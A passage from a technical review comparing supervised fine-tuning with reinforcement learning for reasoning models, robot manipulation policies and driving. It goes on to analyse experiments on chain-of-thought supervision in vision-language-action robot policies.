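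SFT still gains more when compared with Huan and colleagues' stronger RL model, though the gap is smaller. That model gained 10.9 points in programming and 15.1 on the science questions, while eight passes of SFT gained 17.0 and 21.6. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems, budgets and scoring, but it suggests that Huan and colleagues' SFT model did poorly at least partly because it had not trained long enough.

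For each method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest average score across the tests, including the tests with changed rules. This favors methods whose performance fluctuates during training, and an engineer who didn't know how the task would change couldn't choose a checkpoint this way. The selection probably doesn't explain the largest differences, since even the best checkpoint of SFT on fixed answers solved no puzzles with renamed actions, but it could affect the smaller differences between SFT on reasoning and RL.

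The evidence is also mixed on whether to use both methods. According to the October 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, some researchers found that RL alone can do better than SFT followed by RL. Others traced the apparent advantage of some newer ways of combining them to bugs in the training software, and found that plain SFT followed by RL did best once they fixed the bugs. The survey suggests that SFT may generalize poorly because of unfavorable training conditions rather than an inherent inability.

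### Demonstrations made by people

Human demonstrations usually lack the features that helped SFT most in these experiments. A person typically solves each problem once, leaves out the false starts and writes in a style unlike the model's. Collecting eight more solutions from that person would also be expensive.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, training on human-written solutions lowered the model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Many of these solutions were short, some skipped steps, and their quality was uneven, so human authorship may not be the cause. The model-written solutions without reasoning were also short but didn't cause a similar drop, so brevity alone doesn't explain the result.

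*Shape of Thought* (2025) comes closer to separating the effect of correctness from that of style. It fine-tuned models on reasoning written by other language models and on correct reasoning written by people. The model-written reasoning could produce better results than the human reasoning, even when its final answers were wrong. Rewording the human solutions to resemble the model's own writing also improved the results. Human demonstrations therefore work less well partly because they differ from what the model would write. This matches Hou and colleagues' finding that solutions from the RL-trained copy worked better than those from a larger model.

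Software can fix some of this after people have recorded their demonstrations. It can vary the names and instructions in each example, as Lin and colleagues did, and a language model can reword the written solutions. Neither step recovers reasoning that a person never wrote down or methods that nobody used. Asking several people to solve the same problem would help capture more methods, and asking them to record their failed attempts would supply some of the missing reasoning. Rewording doesn't work for demonstrations that are movements, such as turning a steering wheel.

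## Adding reinforcement learning to cloned robot and driving policies

Most robot tests mix policy-induced shift with task shift, because a robot's mistakes change the situation it has to handle next. An arm that knocks over a cup has to deal with a fallen cup, whereas a language model that gets one math problem wrong can start the next one afresh. Engineers have tried using reinforcement learning to train cloned policies further in simulators, on replayed traffic recordings, and on working robots. The simulator experiments have the best controls, while the trials on working robots tend to change several things at once.

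### A simulated arm under three kinds of change

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with RL on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. A simulated arm had to pick up a named object and put it on a plate. The policy's only inputs were the current camera image and the instruction, so it had no memory of earlier steps.

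Both methods trained on 16 objects, 16 table designs and varied positions. The SFT demonstrations came from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. The RL method was PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. The RL policy first imitated 140 demonstrations, which roughly halved the RL training it needed but made little difference to the final result.

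To find out how much data SFT needed, Liu and colleagues trained models on between a few hundred and 64,000 demonstrations. Success leveled off at about 16,000, both on familiar tasks and on tasks with new objects and tables, so they used the model trained on that many for the comparison with reinforcement learning. More demonstrations from the same planner would probably not have helped, though more varied ones might have.

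They then tested three kinds of change. The vision tests used new tables or laid distracting textures over the image. The semantics tests used new objects, receptacles and wordings, or added a second object to choose from. In the execution tests, objects lay outside the training area, the arm started in an unusual pose, or the object jumped to a new place during the attempt. Averaging the published success rates within each group gives:

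| Test | SFT | RL | Relative drop, SFT | Relative drop, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78% | 94% | – | – |
| Vision (5 tests) | 64% | 77% | 18% | 18% |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 54% | 73% | 31% | 22% |
| Execution (3 tests) | 40% | 78% | 49% | 17% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that RL helps most with execution, moderately with semantics and hardly at all with vision. The conclusion about vision holds only for the relative drop. RL had the higher success rate in all 15 tests, including every vision test, but it was already 16 points ahead under the training conditions. (The paper's main text calls the two methods comparable under those conditions, which doesn't fit its own detailed results.)

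The gap was largest when the object jumped during the attempt, with SFT succeeding 29% of the time and RL 75%. After a failed grasp or a sudden move, the SFT policy continued without adjusting, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no such events. The RL policy had learned to try again. Its attempts during training had also covered a wider area and more gripper angles than the demonstrations.

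That wider coverage probably explains much of RL's advantage in execution, but it also means that an "unseen" starting pose may be less unfamiliar to the RL policy than to the SFT policy, because the arm has already been in many odd poses over thousands of attempts. Much of the advantage could then come from correcting policy-induced shift rather than from coping better with new tasks.

As in Procgen, the experiment had no DAgger control, so it doesn't show whether the reward was necessary. Practice with a reward isn't always enough, since GRPO did much worse than PPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's advantage estimates become unstable when every action changes the scene.

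### A stronger cloned policy and a guide for RL

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, July 2026) repeated the comparison with an SFT policy trained on 2,000 demonstrations for 7,500 updates, where the original had used 16,000 demonstrations and 60,000 updates. Average success on the changed tasks rose from about 55% to 62%. The original SFT policy may therefore have trained for too long, as happened in the card game.

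They also tried three ways of combining SFT with PPO. The first started PPO from the finished SFT policy. The second started PPO from the lightly trained model, as Liu and colleagues had, but penalized the model for moving away from the SFT policy's action probabilities. This penalty stayed constant for 100,000 steps and then faded to zero by step 300,000. The third replaced the penalty with the ordinary cloning loss on the demonstrations.

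| Training | Steps of practice | As in training | Vision | Semantics | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| PPO started from SFT | 1 million | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO guided by the SFT policy | 1 million | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% |
| PPO with a cloning loss | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% |

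With this SFT policy, the finding about vision also holds in absolute terms, since SFT and fully trained PPO are only two points apart on the vision tests. PPO also keeps its advantage in execution. Halfway through training, it was 21 points better than SFT at execution despite being worse on the training tasks and the vision tests, so RL's lead in execution can't just reflect greater overall skill.

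The policy that started from SFT gained only five points in execution after a million steps of practice, so practice alone does not guarantee a large improvement. Poyarkov and colleagues froze the main network and trained a small set of added weights. They suggest that these weights become hard to change once they have fitted the demonstrations closely. An already confident policy may also try fewer alternatives, which would leave RL less to learn from.

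Training guided by the SFT policy matched fully trained PPO with half the practice. However, each result comes from only one or two training runs, and the results for different penalty strengths look erratic. Average success on the changed tasks was 77% with a strong penalty, 52% with a weak one and 64% with none. There is no obvious reason for weak guidance to do worse than none, so differences between runs may be large.

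### When more RL does not mean better generalization

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, tested RL on π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They used three simulated benchmarks, including the tasks from Liu and colleagues' study. They also tested a method of their own called DRIVE, which despite its name has nothing to do with cars. The average success rates were:

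| Model and test | SFT | RL | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, training conditions | 36.6% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| π0, changed conditions | 29.2% | 48.1% | 53.4% |
| π0.5, training conditions | 66.6% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| π0.5, changed conditions | 57.9% | 71.1% | 73.1% |

RL again beat SFT under changed conditions, but it gained more under the training conditions (30 points for π0 and 19 for π0.5) than under the changed ones (19 and 13). In Liu and colleagues' experiment, however, RL's average lead was larger on the changed tasks.

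Li and colleagues also tested π0.5 at several points during RL. Success under changed conditions rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, so more RL on the training tasks did not steadily improve generalization. Some of the fluctuation may be noise, but success in training may still be a poor guide to which checkpoint generalizes best, as Jin and colleagues found for SFT.

To see what RL had changed, Li and colleagues ran the SFT and RL versions of π0 up to 256 times from each of 32 starting situations. The SFT policy could often succeed with enough attempts, but it needed 258 on average to collect 64 successes, compared with 123 for the RL policy. With only a few attempts, the RL policy also covered more of the SFT policy's range of successful movements than the SFT policy did. RL seems to have worked at least partly by making the cloned policy's existing solutions more reliable, rather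 than only by finding new ones.

DRIVE rewards a policy for finding different ways to succeed. It runs several attempts from the same starting situation and compares their paths, allowing for differences in speed. Successful attempts earn a larger bonus the less they resemble the others. This is meant to give the policy an alternative when one route to the goal stops working. Hou and colleagues make a similar argument that rare solution methods help language models.

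The controls support this explanation. Li and colleagues separately tested giving every success the same bonus, shuffling the bonuses among successful attempts, and extending the bonus to failures. None of these versions matched DRIVE overall, so the benefit appears to depend on rewarding successes that really differ. The benefit is modest, though, at 5.3 points for π0 and 2.0 for π0.5 under changed conditions.

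They also trained policies in a simulator built to resemble a real two-armed robot, then had the robot ring a bell and press a stapler. With new backgrounds, lighting or distracting objects, ordinary RL succeeded in 64% of 300 attempts and DRIVE in 75%. This is evidence that DRIVE's advantage carries over to a real robot. The test did not include the SFT policy, so it does not measure RL's advantage over SFT.

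### Driving against replayed traffic

Driving researchers found the limits of cloning years before VLAs existed. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo reported in *ChauffeurNet* that even 30 million examples were not enough for a cloned policy to handle complex driving. They also trained the policy on artificially disturbed versions of the expert's driving, an idea close to Pomerleau's shifted images. They added losses that penalized events such as collisions, which gave the policy information about outcomes without RL. The resulting policy drove a real car.

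In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla (2019) reported that cloning achieved the best results of its time on a new benchmark, even in unseen environments. It still suffered from biased data, overfitting, unstable training and causal confusion, and it struggled with other moving road users.

Neither study measured what RL would add. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did so using more than 100,000 miles of human driving from Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Their policy maximizes the RL and cloning objectives together:

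$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The number λ sets the weight on cloning. The reward only subtracts points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. It has no term for making progress or driving smoothly, so the policy has to learn those from the human drivers. The demonstrations are meant to guide the policy in common situations, and the reward to guide it where demonstrations are scarce.

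For the test, Lu and colleagues cut recordings into ten-second scenes and sorted them by difficulty, using a classifier that estimated how likely one of Waymo's existing planners was to have a collision or near miss in each scene. On the hardest scenes, the combined policy had 38% fewer failures than imitation alone, where a failure meant hitting something or leaving the road. Its advantage was smaller on easier scenes.

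MGAIL, one of the imitation baselines, practices in the simulator without a reward, as GAIL does. It also got much worse as the scenes became harder, so the reward seems to have helped beyond what practice alone provides, although the methods differ in other ways too. A policy trained by RL alone failed more often than the combined policy, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly because nothing in its reward discouraged that.

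The hard scenes were rare rather than truly unfamiliar. All the methods did best when trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes, so their training included many scenes like those in the test. The reward also penalized almost the same events that counted as failures in the test.

The results also depend on replayed traffic, in which every other vehicle repeated its recorded movements regardless of what the policy did. A following car would not brake if the policy slowed down, for example, and no driver would make room for it to merge. Lu and colleagues limited this problem by using short scenes and keeping the policy close to human driving. But the 38% figure was measured in replayed traffic, and a policy's failure rate could be quite different among drivers who react.

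Later researchers kept combining the two methods and applied them to newer kinds of models. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, cites several examples. Gen-Drive (2024) fine-tunes a generative driving policy with a learned reward, CarPlanner (2025) plans a car's path using large-scale RL, and AlphaDrive (2025) applies RL and written reasoning to vision-language models for driving.

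### Practice on working robots

Practice is harder for a physical robot than for a simulated one because each attempt takes time, causes wear, and often needs a person to reset the scene. Gao and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which the robot collects a batch of attempts and engineers update the policy between batches.

Physical Intelligence used this approach in RECAP, a method for improving a VLA with its own experience. The company explains that a robot that simply copied its past behavior would keep making the same mistakes. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) decide what the robot should learn from its experience by training a second network to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished.

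Suppose this network estimates that 100 steps remain. If it estimates 80 after the robot has taken ten more steps, the robot is ten steps ahead of the first estimate, and those actions have an advantage of +10. If the new estimate is 95, the advantage is −5. The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with an extra text input that labels each action's advantage as positive or negative. During deployment, the robot always receives the positive label. The policy's loss is still a form of cloning loss, but the label lets it learn from bad attempts without repeating them.

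Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. They compared the final policies with versions that had trained on demonstrations of the same task but had not practiced it. For making espresso and folding a varied set of laundry, practice more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding the varied laundry.

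Those headline results combine RL with more data and, by default, with corrections from people who took control when the robot went wrong. Three narrower experiments make it easier to tell these apart:

| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Human corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 | None | 50% more completed per hour |
| Folding a shirt with its collar facing up | 600 | None | 97% success |
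| Assembling boxes | 960 | In 360 attempts | Twice as many completed per hour |

The first two experiments show that a policy can improve without human corrections. For the collar task, Amin and colleagues deliberately chose a starting position from which the earlier policy often failed, and they added no new demonstrations. People still judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The box result can't be credited to RL alone, because the corrections supplied new expert actions.

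Amin and colleagues trained two other methods on the same T-shirt data to test whether the extra data alone would have been enough. PPO did badly, perhaps partly because it is designed to learn from fresh attempts rather than stored ones. Advantage-weighted regression, which mainly copies the better actions and largely ignores the worse ones, had a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly than RECAP. Both methods use the same kind of advantage estimates as RECAP, so the comparison shows that how a policy uses its experience matters. A direct test of the effect of reward would train a plain cloned policy on only the successful attempts.

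The company also ran its policies for long periods. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and a third assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging. These runs show practical reliability, but they did not include a cloned policy for comparison. Gao and colleagues recommend reporting success, speed, how often people intervene, and how many safety incidents occur, which would make such demonstrations easier to compare.

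### Corrections, speed and the last millimetre

A second method from the company helps separate RL from human corrections. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) freeze the VLA and train a small network to adjust its actions. The network receives the VLA's proposed chunk of actions and a compressed summary of what the VLA has computed. Training aims to raise the expected reward, with a penalty for actions far from the proposal. RL thus has to improve a reasonable movement instead of finding one from scratch.

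Xu and colleagues used this method on the most delicate part of each of four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger, and plugging in an Ethernet cable. The robot practiced each part for between 15 minutes and five hours, not counting time for resets. On the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%.

In *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), Physical Intelligence also trained a DAgger policy to insert the Ethernet cable, using the human corrections collected during RL. It succeeded about as often as the RL policy but gained much less speed. So on this fairly easy task, corrections were enough for reliability, and the added benefit of RL was speed. The median insertion took 228 time steps (about 4.6 seconds at 50 steps a second) with the original policy, 146 (about 2.9 seconds) with a person controlling the robot, and 66 (about 1.3 seconds)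 after RL.

Cloning could hardly have produced that last figure, since half of the RL policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The original policy tended to approach the socket, back away and try again. After RL, the robot usually pushed the plug straight in. If the plug caught, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it, although no demonstration had included wiggling.

The same experiment shows that RL still depends on good policy design. Two other RL methods, which chose one action at a time, failed to learn the task properly. An insertion lasts hundreds of steps and earns a reward only at the end, so it is hard to tell which small movements led to the reward. Choosing actions in chunks of ten reduces the number of decisions. Chunking also helps cloned policies, though for partly different reasons.

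The robots did all this practice on the same tasks they were later tested on. The results are good evidence that RL can correct a policy's own mistakes and make it faster than its teachers, but much weaker evidence about performance on new tasks.

### Cloning what RL-trained robots do

The company's next model, *π0.7*, was better at new tasks and learned mainly by imitation. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained this one general model on human demonstrations, videos of people, failed attempts, and recordings of robots already trained with RL. Labels gave the speed and quality of each robot attempt and marked any mistakes. As with RECAP's advantage label, engineers could use these labels at test time to ask for fast, high-quality behavior.

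Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 matches more specialized RL-trained models on tasks such as making espresso, without further training on each task. This resembles the language-model results in which SFT did well by copying an RL-trained model. The result suggests that not every robot has to practice every task itself, but it doesn't show that robots can do without RL, because π0.7's training data included the output of RL.

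The model could also fold T-shirts with a type of robot that had no laundry-folding examples in the training data. This is a clearer case of task shift than a moved object or a new tablecloth, although the data did include folding examples from other robots. The model could use unfamiliar kitchen appliances too. To load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it followed a person's spoken instructions one step at a time. Engineers can use such instructions to train a second copy of the model to generate the next instruction for the first.

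## Robot ablations that ask why thought supervision helps

A robot policy can also write its own instructions before it moves. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a VLA to do this and raised its success rate from 44% to 66%. Later studies tested which part of the method helps. In several of them, policies trained to write these thoughts kept much of the benefit when they did not write any at test time.

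### Writing before each movement

Zawalski and colleagues used OpenVLA, the same open-source model that Liu and colleagues later used to compare SFT with RL. In their method, *embodied chain of thought* (ECoT), the policy restates the task, writes a plan and picks the current subtask. It then names a movement such as "move left", gives the gripper's position in the image, and lists the coordinates of a box around each object. It outputs the action last. The full output takes about 350 tokens, compared with seven for an action alone.

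The training data were about 60,000 demonstrations, mostly by people controlling a robot arm remotely. Nobody had recorded what those people were thinking, so software produced the thoughts afterwards. An object detector drew the boxes, a program turned the arm's next four recorded steps into a short phrase, and the language model Gemini 1.0 wrote a matching plan. ECoT therefore learns to imitate a plausible explanation of the demonstrator's actions, which may differ from their actual reasoning.

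The comparison policies learned from the same demonstrations, either without thoughts or with only the plan and subtask. Many test tasks involved new objects or instructions.

| Camera view | No thoughts | Plan and subtask only | Full ECoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 44% | 48% | 66% |
| Unfamiliar | 30% | 48% | 64% |

With the familiar camera view, ECoT raised success at putting "the edible object" in a bowl from 25% to 88%, but lowered success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup from 80% to 30%. Each figure comes from about ten attempts.

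In another test, a person could interrupt the robot once per attempt with a comment such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the policy's thoughts to reflect the comment. On the hardest tasks, where ECoT had succeeded 32% of the time, this raised the success rate by 48 percentage points. OpenVLA without thoughts gained less from the same kind of help, which suggests that ECoT's actions depend at least partly on the thoughts it writes.

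But ECoT differs from ordinary cloning in several ways, any of which could explain the gain. The policy learns to predict thoughts as well as actions, conditions its actions on the thoughts it generates, and does far more computation per action.

### A variant for each explanation

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), Chen, Belkhale and colleagues set out to separate three explanations. Several of the researchers had also worked on ECoT.

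One explanation is that learning to write thoughts improves the policy's *representations*, the internal features it computes from the image. A network that has learned to locate the cup for its thoughts may also use that information when it acts. If so, the policy should keep the benefit when it stops writing thoughts. Chen and colleagues tested this in three ways. In *reasoning pretraining*, the model first learns to write thoughts and then trains only on actions. In *co-training*, half of each batch trains it to write thoughts and half trains it to act, but no example contains both. In *reasoning dropout*, it learns to write a thought followed by an action, as in ECoT, but some examples leave out the thought. The model can then act with or without thoughts at test time.

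Thoughts might also help by letting the policy learn the task in stages. Mapping "move left" to the right motor command is fairly simple, so the policy might learn this before it learns the full mapping from image to command. *Scaffolding* tests this explanation by showing the policy the thoughts during training without training it to write them. Some examples again leave the thoughts out so that the policy can act without them later.

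The last explanation is that a longer output simply gives the model more computation. Chen and colleagues tested this by inserting 100, 200 or 300 empty "thinking tokens" before each action during both training and testing.

They ran all these variants on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The benchmark had three versions: the original, one with objects in less familiar positions, and one that also added distracting objects. Each policy attempted every task 50 times in each version, for a total of 121,500 attempts across nine policies.

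| Policy | Thoughts at test time | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA | None | 67.4% |
| Full ECoT | Written before each action | 76.6% |
| Reasoning pretraining | None | 72.8% |
| Co-training | None | 69.3% |
| Reasoning dropout | None | 76.4% |
| Scaffolding | None | 70.3% |
| Empty thinking tokens | Empty tokens only | 63.4–63.9% |

Reasoning dropout kept 9.0 of ECoT's 9.2-point gain without generating any reasoning at test time. This is good evidence for the first explanation, at least in this simulator. The standard errors are only about 0.4 points, but they are based on the number of attempts and don't include variation between training runs.

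Empty tokens made the policy worse, so extra computation is not enough by itself. Extra computation on meaningful thoughts could still help. The policy was also fairly small, with about a billion parameters, and a different model might make better use of the empty tokens.

Co-training, which teaches the policy to write thoughts but not to use them when choosing an action, gained 1.9 points. Scaffolding, which teaches it to use thoughts but not to write them, gained 2.9. Dropout teaches both and gained 9.0, nearly twice the sum of the other two gains. The policy seems to benefit most from learning both skills together.

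Co-training did surprisingly badly, given that pretraining on the same thoughts gained 5.4 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained network uses largely separate parameters for writing thoughts and choosing actions, so better features for writing don't improve the actions. They did not inspect the network to check. Co-training isn't always weak, since the extra loss for predicting instructions in BabyAI was a similar method and helped much more.

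### Results on real robots

Chen and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a real arm with the four most important policies. Each made 111 attempts, for a total of 444:

| Policy | Success | Share of ECoT's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA | 50.5% | – |
| Reasoning dropout | 60.4% | 37% |
| Reasoning pretraining | 69.4% | 70% |
| Full ECoT | 77.5% | 100% |

Writing thoughts at test time now clearly helped, with ECoT scoring 17 points higher than dropout. Each success rate has a standard error of four to five points, so pretraining's nine-point lead over dropout could be due to chance.

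Without written thoughts, the dropout policy tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When the target was high up, ECoT succeeded in 58% of attempts, dropout in 25% and the standard VLA in 8%. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that LIBERO-90 is narrow. Each of its tasks nearly always comes with the same plan and objects, so a policy can memorize what its thoughts would have contained. Memorizing is harder with the real-robot data, which cover thousands of tasks.

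Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, found an even sharper reversal. Their robot receives a demonstration of an unfamiliar task and must then perform it with the objects in new places. Its "thought" is a path of five points, rather than text, that shows where the gripper will go in the camera image. The researchers hid a random share of these paths during training, so the same network could either predict a path before acting or act without one.

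On unseen tasks in LIBERO, the policy succeeded 54.1% of the time when it skipped the paths and 33.3% when it predicted them. On a real robot, it scored higher when it predicted them, with 60.0% against 46.7% on pick-and-place tasks and 71.7% against 65.0% on poking a named toy. Nguyen and colleagues also point to the limited variety of the simulated data, adding that the network had not learned to predict paths reliably from such data and that its mistakes then spread to its actions. Both studies used LIBERO as their simulator, so the reversal might also come from another feature of that benchmark.

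Robots act faster when they skip the thoughts. Chen and colleagues measured 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second with ECoT and 3 to 4 without it, on the same graphics processor. A compromise is to generate thoughts less often. Zawalski and colleagues kept the plan and subtask fixed for five steps at a time without losing accuracy, and Nguyen and colleagues' robot did about as well when it predicted a path only every eighth step, though both tests were small. Other recent methods, including *TacitVLA* (2026) and *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026), use thoughts only in training.

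### Movements, paths and plans

In June 2026, *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* examined which kinds of thought are worth learning. Its researchers, from Xiaomi Robotics and several universities, added thoughts to 978,743 robot trajectories, about 2,600 hours of data, and trained their final model, ERVLA, on all of them. They compared different kinds of thought using only 5,000 trajectories from VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes changed objects and instructions, sometimes after pretraining on 43,807 real trajectories from the Bridge dataset.

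The model in this comparison wrote one or more kinds of thought and then its action. The first row gives its success rate with no thoughts, and the other rows give the change in percentage points:

| Thoughts | No pretraining | Pretraining on Bridge | Pretraining with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Current subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
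| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Path in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Subtask, movement and path | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| All eight kinds | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

The eighth kind, a written reason for the current subtask, also lowered success slightly on its own.

The two useful kinds of thought, movements and paths, are the closest to the action. A movement thought might be "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", and a path marks the gripper's next positions in the image. Software computes both from what the robot did next in the recording. A goal such as "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it" mostly repeats the instruction. Movements and paths therefore seem to help more because the model predicts a rough version of the action before the exact one than because it deliberates.

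Plans and subtasks may still help in combination with other thoughts. With no pretraining, adding the subtask and the movement to the path raised the gain from 4.8 to 7.4 points, though the table doesn't show how much of that came from the subtask. In Zawalski and colleagues' experiment, a plan and subtask alone raised success from 30% to 48% with the unfamiliar camera view. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) started with a full set of thoughts and removed one kind at a time. Removing the description of where things are hurt most, removing the task breakdown also hurt substantially, and removing the movement hurt least. A plan that is useless alone might become useful once other thoughts connect it to objects in the scene, so adding one kind of thought and removing one kind can give different results. The experiments also differed in their test scenes and label accuracy.

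Whether thoughts helped also depended on the pretrained model. ERVLA trained nine models with the same recipe, each with and without thoughts. Thoughts raised the average success rate across the five parts of VLABench from 18% to 30% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest model, but lowered it from about 20% to 14% for PaliGemma-2-3B, the weakest. Long mathematical reasoning similarly failed to help the smallest Qwen model in the SFT experiments.

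### Labels that change from frame to frame

Object boxes and gripper positions did little harm when the model trained only on VLABench, where the labels came from replaying each demonstration in the simulator and were nearly exact. When the model was first pretrained on Bridge, these labels lowered its performance by about six points. Software had to estimate the Bridge labels from real recordings, and its estimates were inconsistent. An object detector may draw noticeably different boxes in two nearly identical video frames, which trains the network to give different outputs for almost the same input. The researchers call this *CoT contamination*.

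Reasoning dropout reduced the damage to a point or less. Half of the training examples had an empty thought followed by the usual action, so the model had to learn to act without relying on a box that might be wrong.

Noise is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers' labelling software computes the gripper's current position and its future path with the same camera geometry, so errors in that geometry should affect both. Yet the path helped and the position hurt. The path labels skip points that are nearly identical, which removes some of the jitter. They also contain information about the next movement, which the current position lacks.

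### Why more thoughts did not always help

The researchers tested whether training on a larger collection of thoughts would help more. They used an *autoregressive* policy, which generates its thoughts and actions as a single sequence of tokens, each depending on all the earlier ones. Pretraining on Bridge alone raised average success on VLABench by 0.6 points, from 28.1%. Adding three more datasets, for a total of about 213,000 trajectories, lowered average success to 3.1 points below the original 28.1%.

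Their explanation is that every action token depends on the whole preceding thought. The thoughts vary in length and quality, so a single wrong coordinate can disturb the action. Errors can compound within one decision because the model trains on the dataset's thoughts but acts on thoughts it generates itself.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. All the policies in the experiment trained with reasoning dropout, so dropout did not prevent the decline. The experiment also lacked an autoregressive policy trained on the same growing collection without thoughts. The extra datasets came from different robots and cameras, which might have hurt such a policy as well.

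In ERVLA, a language model learns to write thoughts in half of its training examples, and a second network produces the action from the language model's internal features. An additional training task makes the language model propose five possible sequences of actions, so its features have to contain information useful for movement. At test time, ERVLA normally writes no thoughts. Unlike the autoregressive policy, it kept improving as the researchers added more data with thoughts.

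| Version | LIBERO-Plus | VLABench |
|---|---|---|
| Full ERVLA | 86.9% | 53.2% |
| No thoughts in training | 70.8% | 40.9% |
| No proposed action sequences | 61.9% | 39.2% |

LIBERO-Plus changes things like the camera, lighting and layout in LIBERO tasks. Training with thoughts raised ERVLA's score by 16 points there and 12 on VLABench, even though the policy did not need to write them during the test. This supports Chen and colleagues' finding that thoughts can improve a policy through training alone. But removing the proposed action sequences lowered performance even more, so the thoughts were useful only as part of a design that connected them to movement. The researchers did not report how ERVLA performed on these tests when it wrote its thoughts.

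The trials on real robots are less informative about the effect of thought supervision. ERVLA succeeded in 55% of 100 attempts, compared with 53% for π0.5. Its lead was larger on indirect instructions such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", at 42% against 31%, but that difference is about three attempts. π0.5 had also learned from some reasoning data, and the trials did not include the version of ERVLA trained without thoughts.

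### Tasks that need a series of decisions

Written thoughts may matter more when the robot has to choose its next step many times. In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated arm that pushes eight blocks into patterns, such as a V. A language model with four billion parameters looks at the scene, writes a thought and gives a short instruction, such as "move the red block left". A separate policy, which does not change during training, carries out the instruction. The language model first learned to copy thoughts and instructions from Gemini 3 Flash, then trained with RL on stored examples, with a reward for instructions equivalent to Gemini's.

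When the researchers stopped this model from writing thoughts, its average success on the nine training tasks fell from 50% to 30%. On five new tasks, it fell only from 40% to 36%. Some of the decline may have come from the unfamiliar response format, since the model had no practice answering without a thought and its RL reward penalized very short responses. Testing a model trained with reasoning dropout would have been fairer.

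Wu and colleagues also trained models that learned from the thoughts but never wrote them at test time. These averaged 34% on the new tasks, compared with 32% for a model that copied only instructions and 40% for the full method. But the full method also used RL, so writing thoughts may account for only part of its lead.

Their results before RL are a cleaner comparison because both models cloned the same examples. The model that copied thoughts and instructions averaged 43% on the training tasks, and the model that copied only instructions averaged 42%. On the new tasks, the averages were 35% and 29%. Most of the gap on the new tasks came from one task, making a diagonal line. The original model was already fairly good at this task, and training it to copy only instructions made it worse. On that task, thought supervision mainly kept the model from losing an ability it already had.

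### Whether the thoughts control the actions

A policy can write sensible thoughts without using them to choose its actions. Two studies tested this in the same VLA, DeepThinkVLA, by replacing its thoughts. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) corrupted the policy's instruction, which lowered its success rate, and recovered much of the loss by supplying the thoughts the policy would have written for the correct instruction. But *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found that changing "grasp" to "release" in the thoughts did not reliably change the movement. The gripper command differed in only 18.8% of the edited action chunks, less than when the researchers replaced the thoughts with gibberish. The policy seems to use its thoughts to identify the goal but not to decide when to close the gripper.

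A model's actions can also improve without better reasoning. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had a person compare a driving model's written reasoning before and after RL in 200 situations. RL often brought the car's planned path closer to the human driver's even when the reasoning had not improved.

### Why the gridworld result differs

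In the gridworld, thoughts at test time mattered a great deal: Hu and Clune's policy became almost perfect when it received the solver's thoughts in place of its own. Part of the contrast with the robot results comes from how the policies were trained. Hu and Clune's action component received a thought at every step, so it never learned to act without one, whereas a policy trained with reasoning dropout practices acting both with and without thoughts. Training the gridworld policy with dropout would show whether it could also keep its advantage without writing thoughts at test time.

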